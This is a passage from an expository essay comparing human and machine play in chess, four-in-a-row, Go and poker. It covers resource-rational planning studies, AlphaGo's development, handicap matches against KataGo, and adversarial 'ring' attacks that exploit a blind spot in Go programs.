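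Learned systems have since found such patterns too. In 2024, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind published *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in chatbots, on 10 million games from Lichess. Stockfish 16 had estimated the chance of winning after each legal move in these games, which gave about 15 billion examples. To choose a move, the network predicts this chance for every legal move and plays the one with the highest, without playing out any replies.

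The largest network, with 270 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Its rating against other programs there was only about 2300, so the higher figure may partly reflect the kinds of mistakes people make in fast games. Lichess ratings are also usually higher than FIDE ratings, and fast games give people little time for the calculation that makes them stronger. The network couldn't plan a sequence of moves and sometimes failed to convert winning positions, so the researchers let Stockfish choose among its moves when several were almost certain to win.

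For each symbol of input, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. A position and a move take about 80 symbols to describe, so comparing 30 legal moves takes around 1.3 trillion operations. A graphics card that performs 100 billion operations per joule would use about 13 joules for this. A 20-watt brain uses 100 joules in five seconds, a typical time for one move in a fast game.

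This efficiency depends on computation done before the game. Stockfish spent about a twentieth of a second on each of the 15 billion examples, a total of 24 years of processor time. The network learned to approximate the results of these searches quickly, much as Jones's Hex programs replaced search with training. People see far fewer positions in years of practice. A person who studied one position every second for 10,000 hours would see 36 million, about one four-hundredth of the number the network was trained on.

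A program that does not search may still look ahead in some sense. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) examined Leela Chess Zero's network as it chose moves without search. In positions with one clearly best line, the researchers could predict the best move two turns later from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. The network had apparently learned to work out some future moves within a single calculation. People who play well at a glance may do the same, so the number of positions they report considering could understate how much their brains calculate.

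Later networks need much less computation. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, changed how the network represents the relationships between squares. Their network matched the earlier transformers with one-thirtieth of the computation. Developers also combine transformers with search. A version of Leela Chess Zero that does this was only 21 points behind the leading engine on one of the lists Banks published in September 2026.

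Examining few positions per move is therefore no longer a strength unique to human players. The remaining difference is that people need far less experience than this network to learn good judgement.

### Penrose's blocked position

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose has long argued that human understanding involves something no computer program can reproduce. In 2017, the Penrose Institute published a chess position as an example. White has a king and four pawns. Black has a king, a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, an advantage of about 29 pawns by the standard piece values.

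Despite this, White can easily draw. The pawns are locked together, and Black's queen and rooks are stuck behind them. Black's three bishops all move on dark squares, so they can never attack the white king if it stays on light ones. White can move the king back and forth and then claim a draw under the 50-move rule. White must also avoid capturing a rook with a pawn, which would let Black's other pieces out.

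A person who understands the position can see that nothing will change. Engines at the time evaluated it as winning for Black because they overvalued the extra pieces. Search did little to correct this because the draw by the 50-move rule was 100 turns away, counting both players' moves, and Black had a great many ways to move the bishops before then.

The error might not affect the result. An engine playing White could evaluate the position as losing and still make the right king moves, because it scored every alternative even lower. The error would do harm earlier in the game if the engine avoided a blocked position that would have saved it, or entered one that it wrongly evaluated as winning. Positions this extreme almost never occur, because Black has to promote pawns to get three bishops on the same colour. Simpler blocked positions, called fortresses, do occur in real games.

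Engines have improved at these positions, though not uniformly. Stockfish now reduces its evaluation as the count towards the 50-move limit rises, which is a crude way to detect that neither side is making progress. Zahavy and colleagues at DeepMind (*Diversifying AI*, 2023) trained a group of AlphaZero players to play in different ways. Together, the players solved twice as many difficult puzzles as the ordinary AlphaZero, including versions of Penrose's position. Monroe and Chalmers found that their transformer could recognise fortresses and trapped pieces that traditional engines struggle with, even though it had no hand-written rule about fortresses.

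## Four-in-a-row and online chess: how well people spend limited thinking

A chess champion loses to Stockfish, but the champion considers perhaps a hundred positions before moving, while Stockfish examines millions. People may therefore play far from perfectly and still choose which positions to consider about as well as anyone could. This is the strongest argument for near-optimality because it only requires that people use their limited thinking well. It also takes the brain's slow neurons as given, so Stockfish's low energy use doesn't count against it.

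### When another look stops paying

Resource-rational analysis applies the idea of bounded optimality to people. Researchers work out how someone would think if they made the best use of limited mental resources, then compare real people with the result. Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning*, score a planning strategy $h$ in an environment $e$ as

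$$RR(h, e) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid h, e] - \lambda \, \mathbb{E}[N \mid h, e]$$

Here $R$ is the total reward from the player's decisions, $N$ is the number of mental operations the strategy uses, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each operation. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. A strategy is resource-rational if no strategy available to the player has a higher score.

The game from the first section, with two endings under move A and two under move B, shows how this works. Suppose the player decides beforehand how many endings to inspect, makes the best use of those inspections, and loses 0.02 points for each one.

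| Looks | Average result | Cost of looking | Result minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.278 | 0 | 0.278 |
| 1 | 0.370 | 0.02 | 0.350 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.04 | 0.392 |
| 3 | 0.444 | 0.06 | 0.384 |
| 4 | 0.451 | 0.08 | 0.371 |

The third look improves the result by only 0.012, which is less than the penalty for taking it, so the player should stop at two. A player who can react to what it sees does slightly better. If the first ending under move A is a loss, A is worth nothing and B cannot be worse, so the player can skip the second look. This reduces the average number of looks to 1.67 and raises the net result to 0.399.

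The right amount of thinking depends on how many points are deducted for each look. If the deduction is 0.01 points, the player should take three looks, and if it is 0.07, only one. Every number of looks from zero to four is best for some deduction. But some ways of using looks are never best. For example, taking one look at each move gives a worse average result than taking two looks at the same move, with the same total deduction.

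### Planning one click at a time

Psychologists can't directly observe a person imagining a future move, so they built a task called Mouselab-MDP in which each step of planning is a mouse click. The player sees a map of routes with a hidden gain or loss at each location. Clicking on a location reveals its value, and the player can stop at any time and choose a route.

In experiments published in 2022, 95 people planned three-move routes through a map with 16 hidden values of −10, −5, 5 or 10 points. They could click to reveal a value, but had to wait three seconds after each click. The researchers calculated the highest average score possible for any given number of clicks. People scored 0.92 points below that maximum and 4.94 points above what they would have scored by clicking at random, so they achieved about 84% of the possible improvement over random clicking. This comparison doesn't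 depend on how much people dislike waiting, because it holds the number of clicks fixed.

About 82% of people's clicks were on a route that looked at least as good as any other so far, compared with 52% for random clicking. The best strategy does much the same, especially when clicks are expensive. It also stops when one route is far enough ahead of the next best. People also tended to stop at that point, but they gave this gap much less weight than they should have.

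People changed their method when the researchers changed the map. They checked the start of several routes if the large gains and losses came at the first stops, but followed one route to its end before trying another if the large values came at the last stops. Each method was close to the best for its map. In a later experiment, people could click anywhere and the largest values were at the end, so many began there and worked backwards.

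On maps where every stop had the same range of values, 92% of their clicks followed a route forwards from a stop they had already revealed, compared with 76% for the best strategy. This lowered their scores very little, because a player who only plans forwards can score almost as well as the best strategy on these maps.

This is good evidence that people can direct their thinking well, but the task is easier than planning in a board game. The values stay on the screen after the player reveals them, whereas a chess player must remember the results of each line. The maps are also tiny compared with the tree of possible continuations in chess.

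### Planning depth in four-in-a-row

van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, chose a game between these extremes. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four by nine squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> positions in which play can continue, so people can't memorise it, but it is simple enough for researchers to model each player's choices.

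Their model scores a position by counting features, such as three pieces in a line with room for a fourth, and weighting each one. It then builds a tree of possible moves and replies. At each step, it extends the sequence that looks best for both sides and updates the scores of the earlier moves. It discards moves that look poor, and it sometimes misses a feature altogether, as a distracted person might. The researchers adjusted the weights, the size of the tree and the rate of oversights until the model's choices matched each person's as closely as possible.

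The model predicted 41% of the moves that 40 people made in games it had not been fitted to, far better than guessing among the empty squares. It also partly predicted how long people would think and where they would look. When 30 people watched short sequences from games, they could tell the model's play from human play only 55% of the time.

To study learning, the researchers had another 30 people play five sessions against computer opponents. The players gained about 90 Elo points. In the model, deeper planning accounted for 36 of these points and fewer oversights for 46. The players' judgement of features did not improve, and may have become slightly worse. Planning depth rose by about one move over the five sessions, although players moved faster in the later ones. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, planning depth rose by a similar amount over 100 games, and judgement of features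 also improved.

*Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary, presents the study as a contribution to psychologists' long debate over whether experts mainly recognise patterns or look further ahead. Van Opheusden and colleagues think the two abilities are connected. Their better players were also better at reconstructing the important features of a position from memory. If players recognise these features faster, they can evaluate more positions in the same time and so search deeper.

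Exactly how far ahead people plan is uncertain. The model fits people best when it plans four to six moves ahead, which is more than players report. One reason is that the model ends its search at a random point, often long after its choice has settled. A version that stops once its choice is unlikely to change gives lower estimates of depth, but they still increase with skill.

These results describe how people search, but they don't show that the search is close to the best possible. The beginners clearly had room to improve, since they played better after a few hours of practice. In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. They planned deeper with more time but played no better, apparently because they overlooked more features at the longest limit. The extra planning seems wasteful, although these players received the same hourly pay however they played, so they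 had little reason to save time.

### Thinking time in online chess

In timed chess, the longer a player thinks about one move, the less time they have for the rest, and they lose if their clock runs out. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) used 12.5 million Lichess games, with 519 million moves, to test whether players save their time for the positions where thinking helps most.

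For each position, they used Stockfish to find the move that looks best after searching only one move ahead, $m_{-C}$, and the best move it could find with a search 15 moves deep, $m_C$. The benefit of thinking is the difference in value between the two:

$$\Delta U_C = U_C(m_C) - U_C(m_{-C})$$

$U_C$ is the chance of winning after a move, ignoring the clock, estimated from the deep search. In one of the paper's examples, the best move in the quick search is to take a pawn with the queen, but the deep search shows that this allows a winning attack that begins with a rook sacrifice. The benefit of thinking is high in that position, and it is zero when both searches choose the same move.

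At all 11 time settings, players thought longer when the benefit of thinking was higher. As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, average thinking time rose by about 0.7 seconds in games with one minute per player and by 6.7 seconds in games with ten minutes. The relationship was stronger in better players, though Russek and colleagues call this difference modest. Within a single game, the correlation between thinking time and benefit was mostly about 0.1 to 0.2, so players often thought for a long time when it didn't help and moved quickly when more thought would have helped.

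Some of this is unavoidable, because players can't know before thinking what they will find. Russek and colleagues also estimated the benefit a player could expect, given how much quick evaluations tend to differ from deep ones. This estimate predicted thinking time better. Players thought longer when several moves might turn out to be best, even when the first choice was correct.

Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, looked at two positions that had each come up more than 12,000 times. Thinking had no benefit in the first and a benefit of about 0.15 in the second. Players in slower games spent much more extra time on the second position than on the first, and only in the second did they choose better moves than players in faster games. The improvement was largest among weaker players, while stronger ones found good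 moves even in the fastest games. Two positions are a small sample, and players choose their own time settings, so those in slow and fast games may differ in other ways.

*Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, by the economists Dainis Zegners, Uwe Sunde and Anthony Strittmatter, compared grandmasters' moves with those of a version of Stockfish weakened to about the same strength, and used a much stronger version to judge both. Surprisingly, when grandmasters moved quickly, their moves were better on average, even though they differed from the weakened engine's more often. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) analyzed more than 80,000 moves from professional games and also found that faster decisions were better.

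This doesn't mean that grandmasters would play better if they thought less, because players probably move quickly when they recognise what a position requires and slowly when they are unsure. The economists controlled for how long an engine needed to analyse each position, but a position that is easy for an engine can be hard for a person. Russek and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which both experts and novices chose better moves when they had more time. Most likely, experience lets grandmasters find many good moves with little search and spend their time on other positions, as a resource-rational player would.

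### First impressions of a new game

People also have to decide how much to think about games they have never played. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 121 games in which players place pieces on a grid. Most were new variations on tic-tac-toe, such as games where the first player to make a line loses, or where one player needs a longer line than the other. The researchers gave 238 people the rules and an empty board, and asked how likely each game was to end in a draw and how likely the first player was to win.

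Their model of a beginner imagines a few complete games between two simple players. These players look only one move ahead. Zhang, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games*, give the formula for an earlier version, in which the value of placing a piece on square $p$ in position $s$ is

$$V(p, s) = 2^{1-d} + 2^{n_1} + 2^{n_2}$$

$d$ is the distance from the centre of the board, on a scale from 0 to 1. $n_1$ is the length of the player's own line after the move, and $n_2$ is the length of the opponent's line that the move blocks, minus a half because people tend to prefer attack to defence. If a win requires five in a row, making a line of three adds 2<sup>3</sup>, or 8, and blocking one adds 2<sup>2.5</sup>, or about 5.7. The simulated players usually choose squares with high values, but with some randomness, so each imagined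 game is different.

With about six imagined games per person, the one-move model explained 81% of the variation in people's average judgements across the games, almost as much as any model could, given how much people disagreed with each other. A model that searched about five moves ahead explained 65%, and random play explained 47%. The one-move model also best explained most moves when 302 people played some of the games for the first time. It did worse on games where making a line loses, which may require a different way of thinking.

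People's judgements were reasonably accurate too. Collins and colleagues could calculate the result of perfect play for 78 of the games, and these results explained 62% of the variation in what people expected. The deeper model came closer to perfect play but examined about 500 times as many positions. A beginner who only wants to know whether a game is worth playing might sensibly accept the less accurate answer.

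However, the study doesn't show that imagining six games is the best balance between accuracy and effort. Collins and colleagues chose six because it best reproduced how much people's answers varied. The earlier version used 20 imagined games, many of which stopped before the end, and it also predicted people's judgements well.

### Whether a good fit shows that people are optimal

The main objection to resource-rational analysis is that researchers often choose the penalty for thinking to match the behaviour they want to explain, which lets them call any amount of thinking optimal. In the game with four endings, taking one look is optimal if the penalty per look is 0.07, and taking three is optimal if it is 0.01.

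Researchers also have to assume which mental operations people can perform. Looking only two moves ahead may be optimal if we assume the player has a small memory, but wasteful if we assume a larger one. When people depart from the predicted optimum, researchers can always add another limitation to explain why. In the clicking task, for example, the researchers suggested that people plan forwards because imagining events out of order takes more effort. This is plausible, but unless someone measures that effort separately, researchers could explain away any mistake in the same way.

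Defenders can reply that it is sometimes possible to measure how much using up time hurts a player's chances. Russek and colleagues note that most earlier work assumed a figure for this, and they calculated one from real games, using how often players won with a given advantage and a given amount of time left. For example, if players in an even position win 50% of games with 60 seconds left and 45% with 40 seconds left, thinking for 20 seconds lowers their chance of winning by five percentage points. It is worthwhile only if they find a move that improves the position enough to make up for this.

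The costs that Russek and colleagues found rise at an increasing rate as a player uses more time. A player who responds well to them should think longer when the benefit of thinking is greater, but each further increase in benefit should add less time. Real players' thinking times follow this pattern, even though the researchers did not use those times to calculate the costs.

The agreement is only approximate. To predict average thinking times, Russek and colleagues still had to freely choose one number, the time a person takes per computation. The calculated policy also speeds up steadily as the clock runs down, while real players were slowest in the middle of the game and responded less to the time they had left. The comparison supports the claim that players sensibly take into account the time that thinking uses up, but it doesn't show how many more games they would win if they used their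 time perfectly.

Another reply is that the effort of looking ahead doesn't justify looking in the wrong place, as with the player who uses one look on each move. The clicking experiments tested whether people look in the right places, and people did well, though less well on larger maps. Consul and colleagues wrote a program that searches for efficient planning strategies, and tested it on routes of up to eight steps in which the most distant stops had the widest range of values. Its strategies first choose a destination by checking the values at the far end, then plan a route to it. These strategies scored higher than people on the resource-rational measure, with the same charge for each click.

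Consul and colleagues then taught people these strategies with demonstrations, which improved the learners' decisions. Before this training, they had not been using the best strategy their brains could run, just as nim players don't before they learn the binary rule. The learners were also new to the task, whereas chess masters have years of practice and can draw on centuries of other players' advice. Chess is far larger than any of these maps, so researchers can't yet calculate the best way for a master to use a hundred looks.

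## Go: handicap stones from perfect play, and learning with and without human games

As in chess, researchers can't calculate the best use of a master's thinking in Go. But Go's handicap system measures the gap between two players even when the stronger one would win every ordinary game. Since 2016, professionals have also been able to learn from much stronger programs, which makes Go a good test of whether they had already reached their limit.

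### How handicap stones measure a gap in strength

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures an opposing group by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Black moves first, so White receives about seven points in compensation. In a handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and starts with two or more stones on the board, and White gives up nearly all of those points.

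We can estimate what handicap stones are worth in points. If seven points make an ordinary game fair, having the next move is worth about seven points. A player who skips a turn goes from seven points ahead to seven behind, a loss of 14. A two-stone game is the same as an ordinary game in which Black moves, White skips a turn and Black moves again. Black therefore leads by about 21 points (7 + 14), and a third stone would add about 14 more.

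Published figures for two stones are a little lower. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), from the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, puts Black's lead at about 17 points. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from 观察者网, draws on the Korean news agency Yonhap and puts the lead at 18.5 points. It also gives Black a 99% chance of winning, presumably if both sides then play like a strong program. A lead of 18.5 points is about 5% of the board, so a player can be close to perfect play in points and still have almost no chance of beating a perfect player.

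A contributor to bayu's forum discussion made this point with an imaginary player more than 1,000 Elo points below perfect play. Under the Elo formula, this player would score about three points in a thousand games against a perfect opponent. Yet that opponent might be unable to give the player even one handicap stone. The contributor would call this player close to perfect, while someone who looked only at results would call the player far from perfect.

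Perfect play is also harder to define in handicap games. White starts in a lost position, so every move loses against perfect replies, and a player who cares only about winning has no reason to prefer one move to another. One solution is to aim for the highest possible score. In *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) built a program that does this on the smaller nine-by-nine board, and found that it could play well with a handicap.

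White could also choose moves that people tend to answer badly. In the forum discussion *3 stones handicap against AI*, Uberdude (2019) suggested that a program trained to exploit professionals' typical mistakes could give them more stones than a perfect player could. Uberdude guessed that professionals might need four stones against the perfect player ("God") and six against the exploitative one ("the Devil").

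### The three-stone belief

Go players have long told a story about a top professional who claimed to be able to match God, meaning a perfect player, with a three-stone handicap. In the discussion that bayu started, one member told it as an old anecdote and another thought the professional was Otake Hideo. The story is hearsay, so it is weak evidence of how many professionals agreed. Nobody could test the claim then, because no player was much stronger than the best professionals.

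Programs were still far weaker than professionals in 2013. According to the encyclopedia article *Computer Go*, the program Crazy Stone needed a four-stone handicap that year to beat Yoshio Ishida, who held the highest professional grade. In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* calls this the first time a computer had beaten a professional without a handicap.

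In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. Lee's win in the fourth game left some doubt about how large the gap between them was. Fortune (2016) reported that before AlphaGo's earlier match against Fan Hui, experts had not expected a program to beat a professional for at least another decade.

A stronger version, AlphaGo Master, removed most of that doubt around New Year 2017 by winning all 60 of its fast online games against leading professionals. Players with a 5% chance of winning each game would lose all 60 less than 5% of the time. A 5% chance corresponds to a gap of about 510 Elo points. One member of the forum valued a stone at 230 Elo points, but called that figure controversial. At that value, the gap would be at least two stones. However, a longer time limit might have helped the professionals more than AlphaGo Master.

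In May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, by three games to none. Ke told reporters that the previous year's version had still seemed quite human, but that this one was "like a god of a Go player", according to Kotaku Australia. His half-point loss in the first game doesn't mean that he nearly won, because DeepMind had configured AlphaGo to maximise its chance of winning rather than its margin, and it would give up points to make a comeback less likely.

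### Two stones against KataGo

A handicap match in July 2026 gave a better measurement. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and received two stones in each. He had five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and, 羊城晚报 reports, could not analyse while he was thinking. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), a course on the match, explains that the organisers chose these terms to give both sides a roughly equal chance.

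He resigned the first game after 245 moves, according to 이 (2026), in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*. He won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. He tried to avoid complicated fights and hold on to his initial lead. 羊城晚报 observes that when a program starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, a human opponent can be almost certain that it has already found a good continuation.

If Black started 18.5 points ahead, Shin Jin-seo lost 14 points of that lead in the second game and 7 in the third. He made nearly 150 moves in the second game and 110 in the third, so he lost less than a tenth of a point per move compared with KataGo. These are the two games he won, so they make him look better than the whole match does. KataGo may also have taken risks because it was behind, which tends to lose points against good replies.

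Three games are too few to show that two stones made the match fair. If he had only a 30% chance in each game, he would still win at least two of the three 22% of the time. Other evidence suggests that two stones are not enough for most professionals. 观察者网 cites a Korean newspaper's report that KataGo had previously beaten professionals overwhelmingly when giving them two stones, and adds that people in the Go world thought even one win would be a success for him.

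The match therefore suggests that the best human player is about two stones weaker than KataGo at 20 seconds a move. KataGo makes some mistakes that a score-maximising perfect player would not, so the gap to perfect play is probably larger, perhaps three or four stones. The old belief may have been only slightly too optimistic about points, but it was much too optimistic if taken to mean that professionals could sometimes beat a perfect player on even terms.

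The handicap results also fit bayu's observation that programs passed the human level without slowing down. Programs went from four stones weaker than a former champion in 2013 to about two stones stronger than the current champion in 2026. These figures come from different people under different conditions, so they give only a rough rate of progress.

### Learning from people, then without them

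These results also bear on the view that a learned system can only approach the people it learns from. On this view, a program trained to predict human moves scores best in training by predicting mistakes as well as good moves, so an ideal imitator would play exactly like the people it learned from. If human behaviour is intractable to learn, as argued earlier, a program might not reach even that level.

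To build the first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind trained a neural network on about 30 million positions from strong players' online games, until it could predict the players' next move 57% of the time. Copies of this network then played each other, and training made the moves of winning copies more likely. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the original, which had only learned to imitate people. DeepMind used positions from further self-play to train a second network to estimate the chance of winning, and AlphaGo combined both networks with search.

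DeepMind trained its next design, AlphaGo Zero, without human games. The program was given the rules and started by playing at random, using a single network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning. For each move, it ran 1,600 simulated continuations, which usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion. Training then adjusted the network to suggest the moves chosen by the search and to predict the winner of the game. The next round of search therefore started from better suggestions and produced better moves for the network to learn from.

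DeepMind reported the results in *Nature* in 2017:

| | AlphaGo, the version that beat Lee | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Human games used | Online games by strong players | None |
| Information about the board | Stones and features designed by people | Stones only |
| Training time | Several months | Three days |
| Special-purpose chips in a match | 48 | 4 |
| Games won in their match | 0 | 100 |

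AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in those three days. A larger version trained for 40 days and beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Master used much the same design and training method, but it began with human games and used features designed by people. The larger network and longer training may explain some of the difference, so this match alone doesn't show that the human games made Master weaker.

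In another, more informative experiment, DeepMind trained two copies of the same network design, one on human games and the other through self-play. The copy trained on human games was stronger at first and always predicted professionals' moves more accurately, but the self-play copy became the stronger player within 24 hours. Beyond that point, a program could improve by playing less like a human expert.

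AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human opening sequences, then dropped some of them in favor of others it had found. It learned about ladders, long zigzag chases in which one side keeps threatening to capture a group, only late in its training, although human beginners learn about them early. It still became very strong, which suggests that human knowledge is not the only route to strong play.

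AlphaGo Zero trained on 4.9 million games, which would take a person over 1,300 years at ten games a day, so the comparison does not show that it learns more efficiently than a person. But human strength clearly isn't a ceiling for a system that learns from the results of its own games.

### How imitation can exceed its sources

A program that only imitates people can sometimes beat all the people it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict moves from records of chess games. Each model was trained only on the moves of players below a certain rating, with no engine evaluations and no self-play.

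The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not clearly exceed its sources. The first two results depended on how the researchers chose a move from the model's predictions. If the model gives move $i$ a probability $p_i$, the program plays it with probability

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

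Here $\tau$ is the temperature, and the sum covers every possible move $j$. At a temperature of 1, the program plays each move as often as the model predicts people will play it. At lower temperatures, it favours the most likely move more strongly. Suppose 40% of players choose a good move and 30% choose each of two bad ones. The program plays the good move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, and about 90% of the time at 0.1.

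Lowering the temperature is much like taking a vote among the players. Suppose five players face a yes-or-no decision, and each is independently right 60% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right:

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 \approx 0.683$$

In a group of five, there are 10 ways for exactly three players to be right and 5 ways for exactly four to be right. The group is right about 68% of the time, although none of its members has improved. A group of 25 is right about 85% of the time. A weak player's worst blunders are often moves that few others would make, so a model that plays the most common choice avoids many of them.

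The gain disappears if everyone makes the same mistakes. If all five players learned from the same book and always give the same answer, the majority is right 60% of the time, just like each player.

Deceptive positions can have almost the same effect, even if the players decide separately. Suppose 60% of positions are easy and the rest are deceptive, and each player is right 90% of the time in the easy ones and 15% of the time in the deceptive ones. Each player is still right 60% of the time overall. But the majority is right in 99% of the easy positions and only 3% of the deceptive ones, or about 61% overall. Adding more players would not help, because most of them would make the same mistakes.

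This may be why the model trained on players rated up to 1500 gained so little. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute its result to a lack of diversity in the games. Stronger players may make fewer individual mistakes that a vote could correct, and more of their remaining errors may come from shared ideas.

Go professionals shared errors of this kind. Before AlphaGo, most thought it was bad to invade a corner at the very start of a game by playing on the third line from both edges. AlphaGo Master did so repeatedly, and professionals soon copied it. A vote among professionals in 2015 would have rejected the move, no matter how many took part. Kotaku Australia reported that after AlphaGo's first win over Ke, the professional Stephanie Yin said some of its moves overturned basic knowledge of the game.

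An imitator can also improve on its sources in ways other than voting. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the removal of independent errors "skill denoising" and adds two other possibilities. In skill selection, a model follows each expert on the problems that expert handles best. It might learn openings from one player and endings from another, and so beat both. In skill generalization, it combines what several experts know to solve a problem that none of them could. The experiments used simulated experts answering factual questions, so they don't show how much imitation alone could achieve in Go.

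Even some systems that imitate human players can therefore exceed human play, but they have no direct way to detect an error that all those players share. AlphaGo Zero could detect such errors because making them lost games, whatever professionals thought of the moves.

### Professionals improved after 2016

People could learn from the programs' games too. In a 2023 study, Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim, Bas van Opheusden and Thomas Griffiths measured this effect using 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning compared with the program's choice. In total, they used 58 billion simulated positions, or about 10,000 per move.

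The quality of professionals' decisions had changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo's victories. Players also made more moves that departed from every earlier game in the collection. Such moves had tended to be worse than familiar ones before programs like AlphaGo appeared, but were more often improvements afterwards.

Professionals must have learned better ways to play using the brains they already had, so before 2016 they were below the optimum even for a human brain. The long period without improvement seems to have come partly from what professionals believed and taught each other, though it could easily have looked like a biological limit.

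The size of the improvement is harder to interpret because KataGo did the scoring. Players who memorised openings from similar programs would score better even if they understood the positions no better than before, so we can't attribute the whole rise to better judgement. KataGo is strong enough that its preferred openings are probably good, but they may suit a program that can handle the complications better than a person can.

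Shin Jin-seo belongs to the generation that grew up with these programs. In January 2019, aged 18, he lost to the Korean program HanDol and told reporters that his generation would find it hard to beat programs even with hard work, according to Aju News. He later studied extensively with AI, and his precise play earned him the nickname "Shintelligence", according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo*. His two-stone wins in 2026 are one sign of how strong a person can become by training with AI, though nobody knows how many stones he would have needed without that training.

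### Superhuman programs with a blind spot

A program can beat every professional and still play imperfectly. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was not good at Go in general.

The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, then loses a large part of the board. Extra search did not reliably prevent this, because the attack could still succeed when KataGo examined up to ten million positions per move.

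A person can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned it from the attacking program's games and then won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help (Choi, *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*, 2023). Professionals would normally beat Pelrine, and KataGo would normally beat the professionals, so his wins complete a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors, which Elo ratings cannot represent.

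People can judge these positions without particular difficulty by following the ring around the board and counting the empty points next to it. KataGo's network presumably learned a shortcut for judging whether a group is safe that works for ordinary shapes but fails when the group forms a ring. Such rings are rare in normal games, so self-play did little to correct the mistake.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by adding examples of the attack to its training. This made KataGo better at resisting the original attack but did not remove the weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a newly trained attacker won 65% of games against a December 2023 version of KataGo that had received this training. In February 2024, Wu added positions from that attack too. Another attacker, which used a larger ring, then won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when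 KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

The researchers also tried repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a network with a different design. New attackers still beat both, usually with another version of the ring. They won less often against the 2024 KataGo, which suggests that the extra training made the attack harder. But each repair mainly taught the program about known examples, and it could still misjudge a ring that looked slightly different.

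Volunteers were still collecting KataGo's mistakes when it played Shin Jin-seo in 2026. Lantz reports in *go lives*, from an interview about the match, that they welcome any position the program misreads so that they can train it on more examples. Most of these mistakes now occur in very complicated fights over whether a group can survive. Shin Jin-seo won by avoiding fights, a strategy that did not depend on such mistakes.

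Go programs can have trouble with rare positions even without an adversary. The 120th problem in *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713, involves a fight across the whole board, and players have analysed it for generations. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes how Wu trained KataGo specially for it. About 70% of the self-play games began from the problem or from positions within it, including lines from earlier human solutions. The other 30% were ordinary games, included so that the program would not get worse at them.

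Human champions have not faced an equally severe test. An attacking program can play KataGo millions of times and learn from every game, while KataGo's network stays the same. Nobody could do this to a professional, who would tire and would notice the trick after losing to it a few times. The website computer-go.info, which lists results between people and programs, warns that someone who plays the same program repeatedly can learn its weaknesses and do better than their real strength would suggest. Unlike a fixed program, a person can adapt during a match, but we don't know how many blind spots a similar search would find in a champion.

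## Poker and matching pennies: distance from equilibrium in people, apes and programs

KataGo was stronger than any professional when researchers found an attack that beats it. They had to find it by experiment, because nobody can calculate how much a perfect opponent would win against a Go program. Researchers can calculate this for the simplest form of poker that people play competitively, so they can measure how far a program is from perfect play.

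Poker also has a different kind of optimum from chess or Go, where a perfect player can always play the best move. In poker, opponents soon learn to fold against a player who bets only with excellent cards, so the player must sometimes bluff by betting with poor cards. Someone who bluffs every time also loses, because opponents stop folding. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that the value of an action depends on how likely the player is to choose it. The best strategy is therefore usually a random mixture of actions, and the right mixture for one hand depends on how the player would have played all the other hands.

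### Exploitability in matching pennies

Matching pennies is the simplest game of this kind. Two players secretly choose heads or tails. One player, the matcher, wins a coin from the other if the choices agree and loses one if they differ.

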